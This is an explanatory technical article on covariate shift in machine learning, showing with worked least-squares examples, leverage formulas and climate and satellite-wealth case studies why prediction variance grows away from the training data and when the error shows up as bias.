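# Covariate shift and the growth of prediction variance away from the training data

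## What are covariate shift and prediction variance?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, or covariates, between training and use, while the relation between input and output stays the same. Most theory about fitted models assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, but in practice they often do not. Prediction variance is one reason a shift makes predictions worse. It measures how much a model's prediction at a given input depends on the random training sample.

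For example, in *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small neural networks to predict monthly rainfall at a given location from three inputs: the air temperature near the surface, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, and the total water vapour in the column of air above. They trained the networks on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested them on data from 2019 to 2025, when the planet was warmer. To check that the climate had shifted, they took global monthly averages of the three inputs and of rainfall, divided the record into five periods, and compared each later period with the first. The evidence of a shift was stronger for periods further from 1979–1988.

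Simulations give a better idea of how much such a shift can increase a model's error. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained a network on a simulated ocean-covered planet, then tested it on the same planet with the surface 8 degrees warmer. The network predicts how clouds and other processes too small for a global climate model heat and moisten the air. Its mean squared error was 172 in the cold climate and 2,167 in the warm one. Part of that rise reflects a harder task, since a network trained in the warm climate has an error of 362 there. The remaining 1,800 or so comes from training in the cold climate. A plain linear regression had a higher error than the network in the cold climate (288) but a much lower one in the warm climate (759, against 643 for a regression trained there).

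### What changes and what stays fixed

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $p(x)$ for the distribution of inputs and $p(y\mid x)$ for the distribution of the output given the input. Covariate shift means

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x).$$

Amos Storkey gives a simple example in his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts the risk of lung cancer from smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke. The ban doesn't change the risk associated with any given habit.

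A joint distribution factors either as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes. In label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms, so a disease's symptoms stay the same when it becomes more common. Suppose 80% of people with flu cough and 20% of everyone else does. If one person in ten has flu, a cough means flu with probability 31%. If half of people have flu, that probability is 80%. Label shift therefore usually changes $p(y\mid x)$, which covariate shift by definition leaves fixed.

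Conditional shift, often called concept shift or concept drift in the literature, is a change in the relation between input and output. For example, Americans use different names for soft drinks in different regions, so a translation system trained in one state can get the word wrong in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation. Adapting to such changes requires new labelled examples.

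It is debatable whether the rainfall case is pure covariate shift. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues argue that the laws of physics hold across seasons and future climates, so the mapping from atmospheric state to outcome does too. Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, argue that climate change alters $p(y\mid x)$ as well as $p(x)$. The answer depends largely on what $x$ contains. Temperature, pressure height and water vapour do not fully determine rainfall. Winds and airborne particles also affect it, and if these change for a given $x$, the average rainfall at that $x$ changes even though the physical laws have not. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats $y$ as random given $x$ partly to allow for such hidden causes. Calling a shift "covariate shift" is therefore always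 a claim about a particular set of inputs, and it is easier to defend when those inputs include most of what affects the outcome.

Storkey also points out that if $p(y\mid x)$ is the same, the right prediction at $x$ is the same, whatever the other inputs look like. For example, ignoring passive smoking, a person's risk does not depend on whether strangers smoke. Covariate shift would therefore not be a problem for anyone who knew $p(y\mid x)$. But a fitted model only estimates it from a finite sample, and the quality of the estimate at each input depends on the data that inform it.

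### The error at a single input

The usual way to take that estimate apart starts from the set-up in *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on learning under covariate shift:

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the true relation and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $D$ be a training set and $\hat f_D(x)$ the prediction of the model fitted to it. Now fix one input $x_0$ and imagine repeating the whole exercise many times: draw a fresh training set from the training distribution, refit the model, predict at $x_0$. Let $\bar f(x_0)$ be the average of all those predictions. The error of any one of them splits into three pieces,

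$$y - \hat f_D(x_0) = \varepsilon + \big(f(x_0) - \bar f(x_0)\big) + \big(\bar f(x_0) - \hat f_D(x_0)\big).$$

Square this and average over training sets and over the noise in the new output. The cross terms vanish, because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $D$, and because the last bracket averages to zero over training sets. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_D(x_0))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x_0)-f(x_0)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f_D(x_0)-\bar f(x_0))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

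In a small example, the training inputs are $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, the true relation is $f(x) = 1 + 2x$, and the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, so $\sigma^2 = 1$. For simplicity, each new training set keeps the same five inputs and redraws only the noise. The model is a straight line fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the training outputs $y_i$. Because the inputs are centred on zero, the line's height at $x=0$ is the average of the five outputs, and its slope is $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$.

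One draw of the noise gives outputs $-2, -2, 0, 4, 6$ and the fitted line $1.2 + 2.2x$. Another gives $-2, 0, 0, 2, 4$ and the line $0.8 + 1.4x$. At $x_0 = 0$ the two lines predict 1.2 and 0.8, and the true value is 1. The predictions average exactly 1 over all possible draws, so the bias is zero. Each prediction at $x_0 = 0$ is the average of five outputs with independent noise, so its variance is $1/5$. Adding the noise variance, squared bias and prediction variance gives an expected squared error of $1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2$.

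Now suppose the true function is $f(x) = x^2$ and we still fit a straight line. The average prediction at zero is the average of $4, 1, 0, 1, 4$, which is 2, while the true value is 0. The error is now $1 + 4 + 0.2 = 5.2$, the sum of the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Taking ten measurements at each input instead of one would cut the variance to 0.02 but leave the squared bias at 4.

A model family is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces $f$ exactly, and misspecified otherwise. The straight line is therefore well specified if $f$ is a straight line, but not if it is a parabola. *Introduction and Problem Formulation* notes that real models are nearly always misspecified to some degree, and focuses on those that are approximately correct, because we learn little from fitting a line to a wildly wiggling curve.

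In the decomposition, $D$ always comes from the training distribution. The test distribution matters only when we average the error over the inputs the model receives in use. Covariate shift therefore changes how often each $x_0$ occurs, but not the noise, bias or variance at that $x_0$. A model can have very high variance at some input before the shift without anyone noticing, because no test case has fallen there.

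The error of 2,167 in the simulation by Beucler and colleagues might be mostly bias or mostly variance, because a single error figure cannot be split into the two. They also report that different ways of training a network on the same data can produce drastically different predictions outside the training climate. This hints at variance, although changing the training method is a different experiment from drawing new training data. Other results look more like bias. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine-learning weather models trained on the present climate still forecast skilfully in a climate 2.9 degrees warmer, but that two of them drift back towards the colder climate of their training. Chance differences in the training sample do not usually push forecasts across the whole globe in the same direction.

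### Three things called variance

The word "variance" turns up in this subject for three different quantities. The example keeps them apart:

- The spread of retrained predictions at a fixed input. At $x_0 = 0$ it is 0.2. More training data shrinks it.
- The noise in the labels, $\sigma^2$, which is 1. No amount of data removes it, and it would be there even if $f$ were known.
- The spread of one model's predictions across different test inputs. At $x = 4, 5, 6$ the line $1.2 + 2.2x$ gives 10, 12.2 and 14.4, with a variance of about 3.2. The true line gives 9, 11 and 13, with a variance of about 2.7, so a perfect model has plenty of this kind.

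In this reference, prediction variance means how much predictions at a fixed input vary across retrained models. If a model's outputs become more spread out over the years in an experiment, that may be only because its inputs did, which is different from an increase in prediction variance.

### Describing where the inputs lie

With several inputs, the first summary of a cloud of data is its covariance matrix. It is a square table with each input's variance on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, the covariance of each pair, which is positive when the two rise and fall together. Take temperature and water vapour, each rescaled to variance 1, with covariance 0.8:

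$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A principal component is the direction along which the data vary most after the variation along any earlier components has been removed. Here the first component is "both rise together", with variance 1.8, or 90% of the total, and the second is "one rises while the other falls", with variance 0.2. A warm, dry month would be unremarkable on each input separately but lie far out along the second component. Variance can be even more concentrated in real data. In the global monthly averages that Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used, two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variance of four quantities.

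The density ratio at a point $x$ is the test density divided by the training density, $w(x) = p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. If training inputs are spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$, their density is 0.25. If test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, their density is 1, so the ratio is 4 between 1 and 2 and 0 in the rest of the training range. Correction methods weight each training example by this ratio.

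The support of a distribution is the region where it puts data. In the case just given, the test support lies inside the training support, and every test input has training examples around it. If the test inputs move to $x = 6$, the training density there is zero, so the ratio is infinite. *Introduction and Problem Formulation* rules this out by assuming a finite ratio everywhere, which forces the test support to lie within the training support. But the support can also include regions where data are very rare. A normal distribution has the entire line as its support, yet only about one draw in a billion lands more than six standard deviations above the mean, so a model tested there has, in practice, no training data nearby. Extrapolation therefore means prediction outside the region that the training data actually cover.

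Within the region the training data cover, a shift moves weight onto places where there are data, though perhaps not many. Outside it, only the form of the model connects the prediction to the data. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) describes a network that was trained only on a reference climate and failed in much warmer ones. A network trained on half a year of the reference climate and half a year of a climate 4 degrees warmer worked in the climates in between, which were not in its training data.

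Whether an input falls outside the training data depends on how the inputs are described. Warmer air can hold more water, so the water content of air in a warm climate reaches values higher than any in cold-climate data. Relative humidity, which is the water content as a fraction of the maximum the air can hold, stays mostly between 0 and 1 in both climates. When Beucler and colleagues re-expressed humidity this way, and made similar changes to temperature and to the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface, the cold-trained network's error in the warm climate dropped from 2,167 to 422.

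The five-point example cannot be rewritten this way, because its only input is $x$ itself. The two fitted lines, $1.2 + 2.2x$ and $0.8 + 1.4x$, differ by 0.4 at $x = 0$ but by 5.2 at $x = 6$, where they predict 14.4 and 9.2. The gap is this large even though both lines come from the right family of models and the noise in the data was never larger than 1.

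## Why does prediction variance grow as inputs move away from the training data?

The two lines fitted in the five-point example give similar predictions at $x = 0$ and very different ones at $x = 6$, because noise in the training outputs gave them different slopes. For least squares, we can calculate exactly how much this noise affects the prediction at any input.

### A straight line in one input

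Write $\bar x$ for the mean of the $n$ training inputs, $\bar y$ for the mean of the outputs, and $S_{xx} = \sum (x_i - \bar x)^2$ for the total squared spread of the inputs. A least-squares line always passes through the point $(\bar x, \bar y)$, so its prediction at $x_0$ is

$$\hat f_D(x_0) = \bar y + \hat b\,(x_0 - \bar x), \qquad \hat b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar x)\,y_i}{S_{xx}}.$$

Noise enters through both terms. The height $\bar y$ contains the average of $n$ independent noise values, which has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The slope $\hat b$ contains $\sum (x_i - \bar x)\varepsilon_i / S_{xx}$, which has variance $\sigma^2/S_{xx}$. These two errors are uncorrelated, because the deviations $x_i - \bar x$ add up to zero. The prediction multiplies the slope error by $x_0 - \bar x$, which multiplies its variance by $(x_0 - \bar x)^2$. Adding the two parts gives

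$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat f_D(x_0)\big] = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}\right].$$

In the five-point example, $n = 5$ and $S_{xx} = 10$, so the variance is 0.2 at $x_0 = 0$ and 3.8 at $x_0 = 6$.

The next example uses a larger training set of $n = 100$ inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $S_{xx} = 100$. The noise variance is again 1.

| $x_0$ | Variance from the height | Variance from the slope | Prediction variance | Expected squared error on a new outcome |
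|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 |

If the true relation is a straight line, the bias is zero in every row. The noise averages to zero over training sets, so the average fitted line matches the true line at both $x_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 10$, and the whole increase in error between them is variance.

The standard deviation of the slope here is 0.1. A slope error of 0.1 doesn't change the prediction at the mean input, but it moves the prediction by 0.3 at $x_0 = 3$ and by 1 at $x_0 = 10$. The slope estimate depends only on how outputs on the right of the training range differ from those on the left. If noise raises the outputs on the right, the fitted line tilts up, and the resulting error grows by the same amount with each unit of distance from the mean input.

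Writing the prediction as a weighted sum of the training outputs also shows why its variance grows. In the five-point example, the prediction at $x_0 = 0$ gives each output a weight of 0.2, which is an ordinary average, so the noise partly cancels. At $x_0 = 6$ the weights are $-1.0, -0.4, 0.2, 0.8$ and $1.4$. They still add up to 1, but the prediction now depends on a difference between large multiples of the outputs. With independent noise of variance 1, the prediction variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.2 at $x_0 = 0$ and 3.8 at $x_0 = 6$.

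The growth is slow when data is plentiful. The prediction variance reaches the noise variance at about $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 10 standard deviations for 100 examples and 100 standard deviations for 10,000 examples. A straight line in one input can therefore extrapolate a long way, if the true relationship is linear. Variance is a more serious problem when the model has many inputs, or many terms built from one input.

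### Several inputs

With several inputs, $x$ is a vector, whose first entry is 1 if the model has a constant term. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ holds the true coefficients. Least squares estimates them by

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon.$$

The error of the prediction $x_0^\top\hat\beta$ is then $x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$. Each noise value has variance $\sigma^2$, so the variance of this sum is

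$$\sigma^2\, x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X (X^\top X)^{-1}x_0 = \sigma^2\, x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0.$$

The factor $x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_0$ is the leverage of $x_0$. With one input and a constant term, it reduces to the bracketed expression in the formula for the straight line.

Leverage averages $p/n$ over the training inputs, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. In the five-point example, the leverages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which average $2/5$. Outside the training set, leverage has no upper limit. It doesn't depend on the outputs or the true coefficients, so anyone with the training inputs can compute it for a new input before its outcome is known.

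For an example with two inputs, suppose they are uncorrelated and centred on zero, with training variances of 1 and 0.01, and $n = 100$. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the constant term. (Including it would add 0.01 to every figure below.) Then $X^\top X$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the leverage of a point $(a, b)$ is

$$\frac{a^2}{100} + b^2.$$

The points $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ are equally far from the centre of the data, but their leverages are 0.09 and 9. An input reaches a leverage of 1 at 10 units from the centre along the first direction but at only 1 unit along the second, and both distances equal 10 training standard deviations. Leverage therefore measures distance relative to the training data's spread in each direction, so an input can have high leverage even though its raw values look ordinary.

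### From one input to a whole test set

To get the error on a whole test set, we average the leverage over the test inputs. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022) gives the result for centred inputs:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where $\hat\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ are the covariance matrices of the training and test inputs and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the trace is $p$ and the second term is $\sigma^2 p/n$.

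Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, split this trace into contributions from separate directions. Let $s_i$ be the sum of squares of the training inputs along their $i$-th principal direction, and $t_j$ the sum of squares of the test inputs along their own $j$-th principal direction. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the total squared error over the test set, leaving out the noise in the test outcomes:

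$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,\frac{t_j}{s_i}.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the overlap of the two directions, the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The derivation starts from the prediction error, which is just the training noise passed through the least-squares formula. Squaring that error and averaging over the noise leaves $\sigma^2$ times a trace, and writing both matrices in terms of their principal directions gives the double sum.

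For centred inputs, $s_i$ is $n$ times the training variance along one direction, and $t_j$ is the number of test inputs times the test variance along another. The average error per test input is therefore $\sigma^2/n$ times the sum of the ratios of test variance to training variance, with each ratio weighted by the overlap between its two directions.

In the two-input example, the training and test directions coincide, so every overlap is 1 or 0. Without a shift, the average prediction variance is

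$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{0.01}{0.01}\right) = 0.02.$$

If the test variance of the second input rises to 1, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.01}\right) = 1.01.$$

The prediction variance is about 50 times higher, although the second input now varies only as much as the first one always did. Eyre and colleagues call this *spectral inflation*, meaning that test inputs vary a lot along a direction in which training inputs varied very little. "Spectral" refers to the set of a matrix's eigenvalues (its spectrum), which here are the sums of squares $s_i$ and $t_j$.

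The overlaps matter when inputs are correlated. In the earlier temperature and water vapour example, the training variance is 1.8 along "both rise together" and 0.2 along "one rises while the other falls". Suppose that in the test data the two inputs keep their variances of 1 but become uncorrelated. Temperature alone and vapour alone can then serve as the test directions, and each has an overlap of one half with each training direction. Each contributes $0.5/1.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 2.78$, so with 100 training examples and noise variance 1, the average prediction variance is $5.56/100 = 0.056$, up from 0.02. Checking each input's mean and variance separately would not reveal this shift.

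Some shifts make the error smaller. In one of a family of examples in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) give the training inputs variance 2 along a third of the directions and 0.5 along the rest. If the test inputs vary equally in all directions, with the same total variance, the ratio of test to training variance averages 1.5 across directions, and the error is 50% higher than without a shift. If the test inputs concentrate further on the high-variance directions, with variances of 2.67 and 0.17, the ratio averages 0.67 and the error falls by a third. Tripuraneni et al. also prove that, for least squares, a shift cannot raise the error if it keeps total variance the same or lower and changes the ratio in favour of the directions with more training variance.

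Their calculation also redraws the training inputs, as the definition of prediction variance requires, whereas the formulas above redraw only the noise. For normally distributed inputs and no constant term, the exact result replaces $n$ by $n - p - 1$. With 100 examples, this means dividing by 97 for 2 input variables, which barely changes the variance, and by 49 for 50 input variables, which roughly doubles it.

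### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3.1 requires the true relation to be linear in the inputs the model receives, with the same coefficients in training and in use. The noise must be independent across examples and have the same variance everywhere. The theorem also assumes that the true coefficient vector and all test inputs lie in the span of the training inputs, meaning that each is a weighted sum of training inputs.

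The span condition rules out directions in which the training inputs never vary. If the second input had been zero in every training example, the data would contain no information about its coefficient. The version of least squares that Eyre and colleagues use picks the smallest coefficients that fit, so it would set this one to zero for every training set. Because the coefficient would never change, any resulting error would be bias. Large prediction variance comes from directions in which the training inputs vary only slightly, because least squares estimates the coefficients there imprecisely.

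Eyre and colleagues simulated least squares regression under covariate shift with two inputs. The inputs had variances of 5 and 0.00001 in training and 1 and 40 in testing, so the second input's variance was 4 million times larger in testing. Over ten random draws, the squared error averaged 2.54 million. Without a shift, when the variances were 1 and 40 in both training and testing, it averaged 1.68. Repeating the shifted experiment with three different sets of true coefficients gave the same average each time, as the formula predicts, because it does not include the true coefficients. The standard deviation across draws was 3.84 million, which is larger than the mean. This is expected because nearly all of the error comes from one badly estimated coefficient, which is close to the truth in some draws and far from it in others.

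The variance ratio works differently in models with more coefficients than training examples. Many settings of the coefficients then fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the smallest of them. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) proves bounds on its variance. The widest directions contribute the same ratio of test to training variance as before. But if there are enough thin directions, each of them contributes at most about

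$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n \times \text{test variance} \times \text{training variance}}{(\text{total training variance of all thin directions})^2},$$

up to a constant factor. Take 100 examples, noise variance 1, and 10,000 thin directions with training variance 0.01 each. If the test variance along one of them rises to 1, that direction contributes about 0.0001. In the two-input example, the same rise along a single thin direction contributed 1. The minimum-norm fit spreads the noise over thousands of small coefficients, so no single one has a large error. It spreads any true signal in the same way, which introduces bias.

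### Spectral inflation in a trained network

Neural networks are nonlinear in their inputs, but their last layer is usually linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so Eyre and colleagues applied the theorem to those features. They used PovertyMap, a task from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. The network predicts a survey-based index of household wealth from a satellite image of a place in Africa. Surveys are expensive, so the aim is to train on countries that have them and predict for countries that don't. According to *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), PovertyMap has 10,000 training images from 13 countries, a test set of 1,000 images from the same countries, and another of 4,000 images from 5 other countries.

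They computed the features of the training images and of each test set, found the principal directions of the test features, and calculated how much each direction contributes to the error formula, adjusting for differences in test set size. Spectral inflation was much greater for images from other countries than for new images from the training countries.

This shows that the pattern in the formula occurs in real features, but it does not directly measure prediction variance. Measuring that would have required retraining the network on fresh samples, which would also change the features. The formula also assumes that wealth depends on the features in the same way in every country, but *WILDS* notes that economic and cultural differences between countries may be significant.

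It is also unclear how much this inflation hurts predictions. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an 18-layer image network trained on PovertyMap reached a correlation of 0.868 between predicted and actual wealth on new images from its training countries, and 0.830 on ten other countries. That drop is fairly small, but correlation misses some errors that squared error counts, since it does not change if all the predictions are too high by the same amount or too spread out by the same factor.

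In another experiment, Eyre and colleagues measured prediction errors directly. They trained small networks to predict either crime rates in US communities or the reaction times of video-game players, and tested them on data from other states or other skill leagues. They then replaced each network's last layer with the exact least-squares fit, which minimizes squared error on the training data for the same features. On the shifted test data, however, the root-mean-square error rose from 0.134 to 0.142 for crime rates and from 6.27 to 6.88 for reaction times. A likely reason is that exact least squares fits a coefficient to every thin direction, however noisy, while ordinary training stops before those coefficients grow large. Ordinary overfitting could also explain part of the rise, because it raises test error even without a shift.

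### More flexible curves

A polynomial is a linear model whose inputs are $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on, so the leverage formula applies to it unchanged. Return to the example with 100 training inputs of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that their higher moments, such as the averages of $x^4$ and $x^6$, match those of a normal distribution. Then $x$, $(x^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x^3-3x)/\sqrt{6}$ are uncorrelated in the training data, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction variance of a cubic is

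$$\frac{\sigma^2}{100}\left[1 + x_0^2 + \frac{(x_0^2-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(x_0^3-3x_0)^2}{6}\right],$$

and dropping the last term gives the variance of a quadratic.

| Fitted curve | $x_0 = 0$ | $x_0 = 3$ | $x_0 = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| Quadratic | 0.015 | 0.42 | 50 |
| Cubic | 0.015 | 0.96 | 1,618 |

If the truth is a straight line, all three models are well specified, because the extra coefficients in a quadratic or cubic can be zero. The bias is zero in every cell, and the differences between rows come from the variance added by estimating unnecessary coefficients. The difference is very large at $x_0 = 10$, but in the middle of the data it is 0.005, which would be very hard to notice in a test on held-out training data.

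An input of 10 is 10 training standard deviations from the training mean along $x$, but 396 along the cubic term, which grows with the cube of $x$. Far from the data, the prediction variance of a polynomial of degree $d$ grows like $x_0^{2d}$, so its standard deviation grows as fast as the polynomial's highest power.

This pattern fits the warm-climate simulation by Beucler and colleagues, where plain linear regression had a lower error than the neural network. But a neural network is not a polynomial, and other kinds of model behave differently far from their data. The variance of a typical Gaussian process, for example, levels off.

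### What lowers the variance

More training data of the same kind lowers the variance everywhere by the same factor. In the straight-line example, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 400 reduces it from 1.01 to about 0.25 at $x_0 = 10$ and from 0.01 to 0.0025 at $x_0 = 0$. Halving the standard deviation of the noise has the same effect. In both cases, the variance at $x_0 = 10$ remains 101 times that at $x_0 = 0$.

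Spreading the training inputs more widely does change the ratio. Suppose we have 100 inputs, all of which must lie between $-2$ and $2$. If they are evenly spaced, $S_{xx}$ is about 133 and the variance at $x_0 = 10$ is about 0.76. If half are at $-2$ and half at $2$, $S_{xx}$ is 400 and the variance is 0.26. But with only two distinct inputs, we can't tell from the data whether the true relation is curved.

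With several inputs, new examples help most if they vary along the directions in which the training inputs vary little. In the two-input example, where the shift raised the average variance to 1.01, another 100 examples from the original training distribution would halve it to 0.505. Ten examples in which both inputs have variance 1 would reduce it to 0.10, because they raise the sum of squares along the second direction from 1 to 11. Reaching 0.10 with the original distribution would take about 1,000 examples in total.

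*Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of pooling for two datasets with the same true coefficients, where one dataset's inputs follow the test distribution. The variance depends on the inverse of the sum of the two datasets' $X^\top X$ matrices, so one dataset can fill in directions that the other covers thinly. In one family of examples, adding data with a different input distribution always gives lower error than adding data that match the test distribution if the added dataset is smaller than the original one, but matching data give lower error if it is larger. A large added dataset dominates the sum, so the directions it covers thinly remain thinly covered.

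Rescaling the inputs does not reduce the prediction variance of least squares. Multiplying the second input by 10 would raise its training variance to 1, but it would also raise its test variance from 1 to 100 and leave the predictions unchanged. Averaging repeated fits to the same data doesn't reduce the variance either, because least squares gives the same coefficients every time. The repeated fits give identical predictions even at $x_0 = 10$, where the prediction variance is 1.01.

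Nobody has yet observed the inputs that would most help predict rainfall in a warmer climate. Simulations can supply some of them, as they did for the network trained partly on a climate 4 degrees warmer. The variance then falls for the same reason as in the two-input example, but the predictions are unbiased only if the simulation correctly represents the relation between inputs and outputs.

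## When does the error appear as bias instead?

The variance formulas for least squares assume that the model family contains the true relation and that the fitting method does not shrink the coefficients towards zero. When both conditions hold, predictions averaged over repeated retraining equal the true value at every input, however far it is from the training data, so a shift can add variance but not bias. If either condition fails, most of the extra error can be bias.

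### One curve, two models

Take 100 training inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keep the noise variance at 1, and give the true relation a slight bend:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1x^2.$$

Over these inputs, $x^2$ averages 1 and is uncorrelated with $x$, so the average least-squares line is $0.1 + x$. It differs from the true function by $0.1(x^2 - 1)$. At $x = 10$ the true value is 20 and the average line predicts 10.1, which gives a squared bias of about 98. A fitted quadratic has no bias anywhere, because the true function is quadratic.

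| $x_0$ | Line: squared bias | Line: variance | Quadratic: squared bias | Quadratic: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 98 | 1.0 | 0 | 50 |

These variances come from noise in the outputs alone. Drawing new inputs as well adds about 0.1 to the line's variance at $x_0 = 10$, because the slope then depends slightly on which part of the curve the sample covers.

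Both models do badly at $x_0 = 10$ because the training data contain little information about curvature. The least-squares estimate of the coefficient on $x^2$ has a standard error (its standard deviation across training sets) of 0.07, and the true coefficient is only 0.1. The quadratic model gets a different estimate of this coefficient from each training set, and its prediction at $x_0 = 10$ multiplies the estimation error by 99. The line in effect sets the coefficient to zero for every training set, so this error is the same each time and counts as bias.

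Which model has the lower error depends on the size of the true curvature. If the coefficient on $x^2$ is $c$, the line's expected squared error exceeds the quadratic's by

$$(x_0^2 - 1)^2\left(c^2 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right),$$

where $1/200$ is the squared standard error of the estimated coefficient. The sign of this difference is the same at every input. If $c$ is smaller than 0.07, the line is better both near the data and far from it, even though it is misspecified. If $c$ is larger, the quadratic is better. Moving further from the data only changes how much the choice matters. With $c = 0.1$, the expected squared errors on new outcomes from the training distribution are 1.04 for the line and 1.03 for the quadratic, while at $x_0 = 10$ they are 100 and 51.

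Increasing the training set to 400 examples reduces the quadratic's variance at $x_0 = 10$ from 50 to about 12.5, but the line's squared bias stays at 98. Moving the training inputs closer to $x_0 = 10$ would reduce the line's bias, because least squares finds the line that best fits the curve where the training inputs are. Importance weighting can help a misspecified model for the same reason.

A small change to the true function can also make the quadratic biased far from the data. If the truth includes an extra term $0.01x^3$, the quadratic's average squared bias within the training distribution is 0.0006, too small to notice, but its squared bias at $x_0 = 10$ is 94. A cubic would remove that bias, but its variance there is about 1,600. By contrast, a model that reverts to a constant far from its data can have almost no variance there and a very large bias.

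### Shrinkage trades variance for bias

Leaving out the $x^2$ term forces its coefficient to zero. Ridge regression pulls every coefficient only part of the way towards zero, by minimizing the squared error on the training data plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients.

Consider a single principal direction of the training inputs. Let $s$ be the sum of squares of the training inputs along it, $b$ the true coefficient and $\hat b$ the least-squares estimate. Ridge regression replaces $\hat b$ by

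$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\hat b.$$

Since $\hat b$ averages $b$ and has variance $\sigma^2/s$, the ridge coefficient has bias $-\lambda b/(s+\lambda)$ and variance $\sigma^2 s/(s+\lambda)^2$. At an input $x_0$ units along this direction, the expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the new outcome, is

$$x_0^2\left[\underbrace{\frac{\lambda^2 b^2}{(s+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2 s}{(s+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{variance}}\right].$$

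*Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) gives the corresponding sums over all directions for new outcomes at the training inputs, where the values of $x_0^2$ add up to $s$. Under covariate shift, the test inputs' sum of squares replaces this $s$, but the amount of shrinkage still depends on the training data.

In the two-input example, the training variance along the thin direction is 0.01 and $n = 100$, so $s = 1$. Suppose the test variance along that direction rises to 1 and the penalty is 1.

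| True coefficient | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Least squares | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Ridge | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | Direction dropped | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Least squares | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ridge | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Direction dropped | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Ridge cuts the variance to a quarter in both cases. The bias it adds depends on the true coefficient, which can be estimated only roughly from the training data because the standard error of $\hat b$ is 1. Along the wide direction, where $s = 100$, the same penalty shrinks the coefficient by only 1%.

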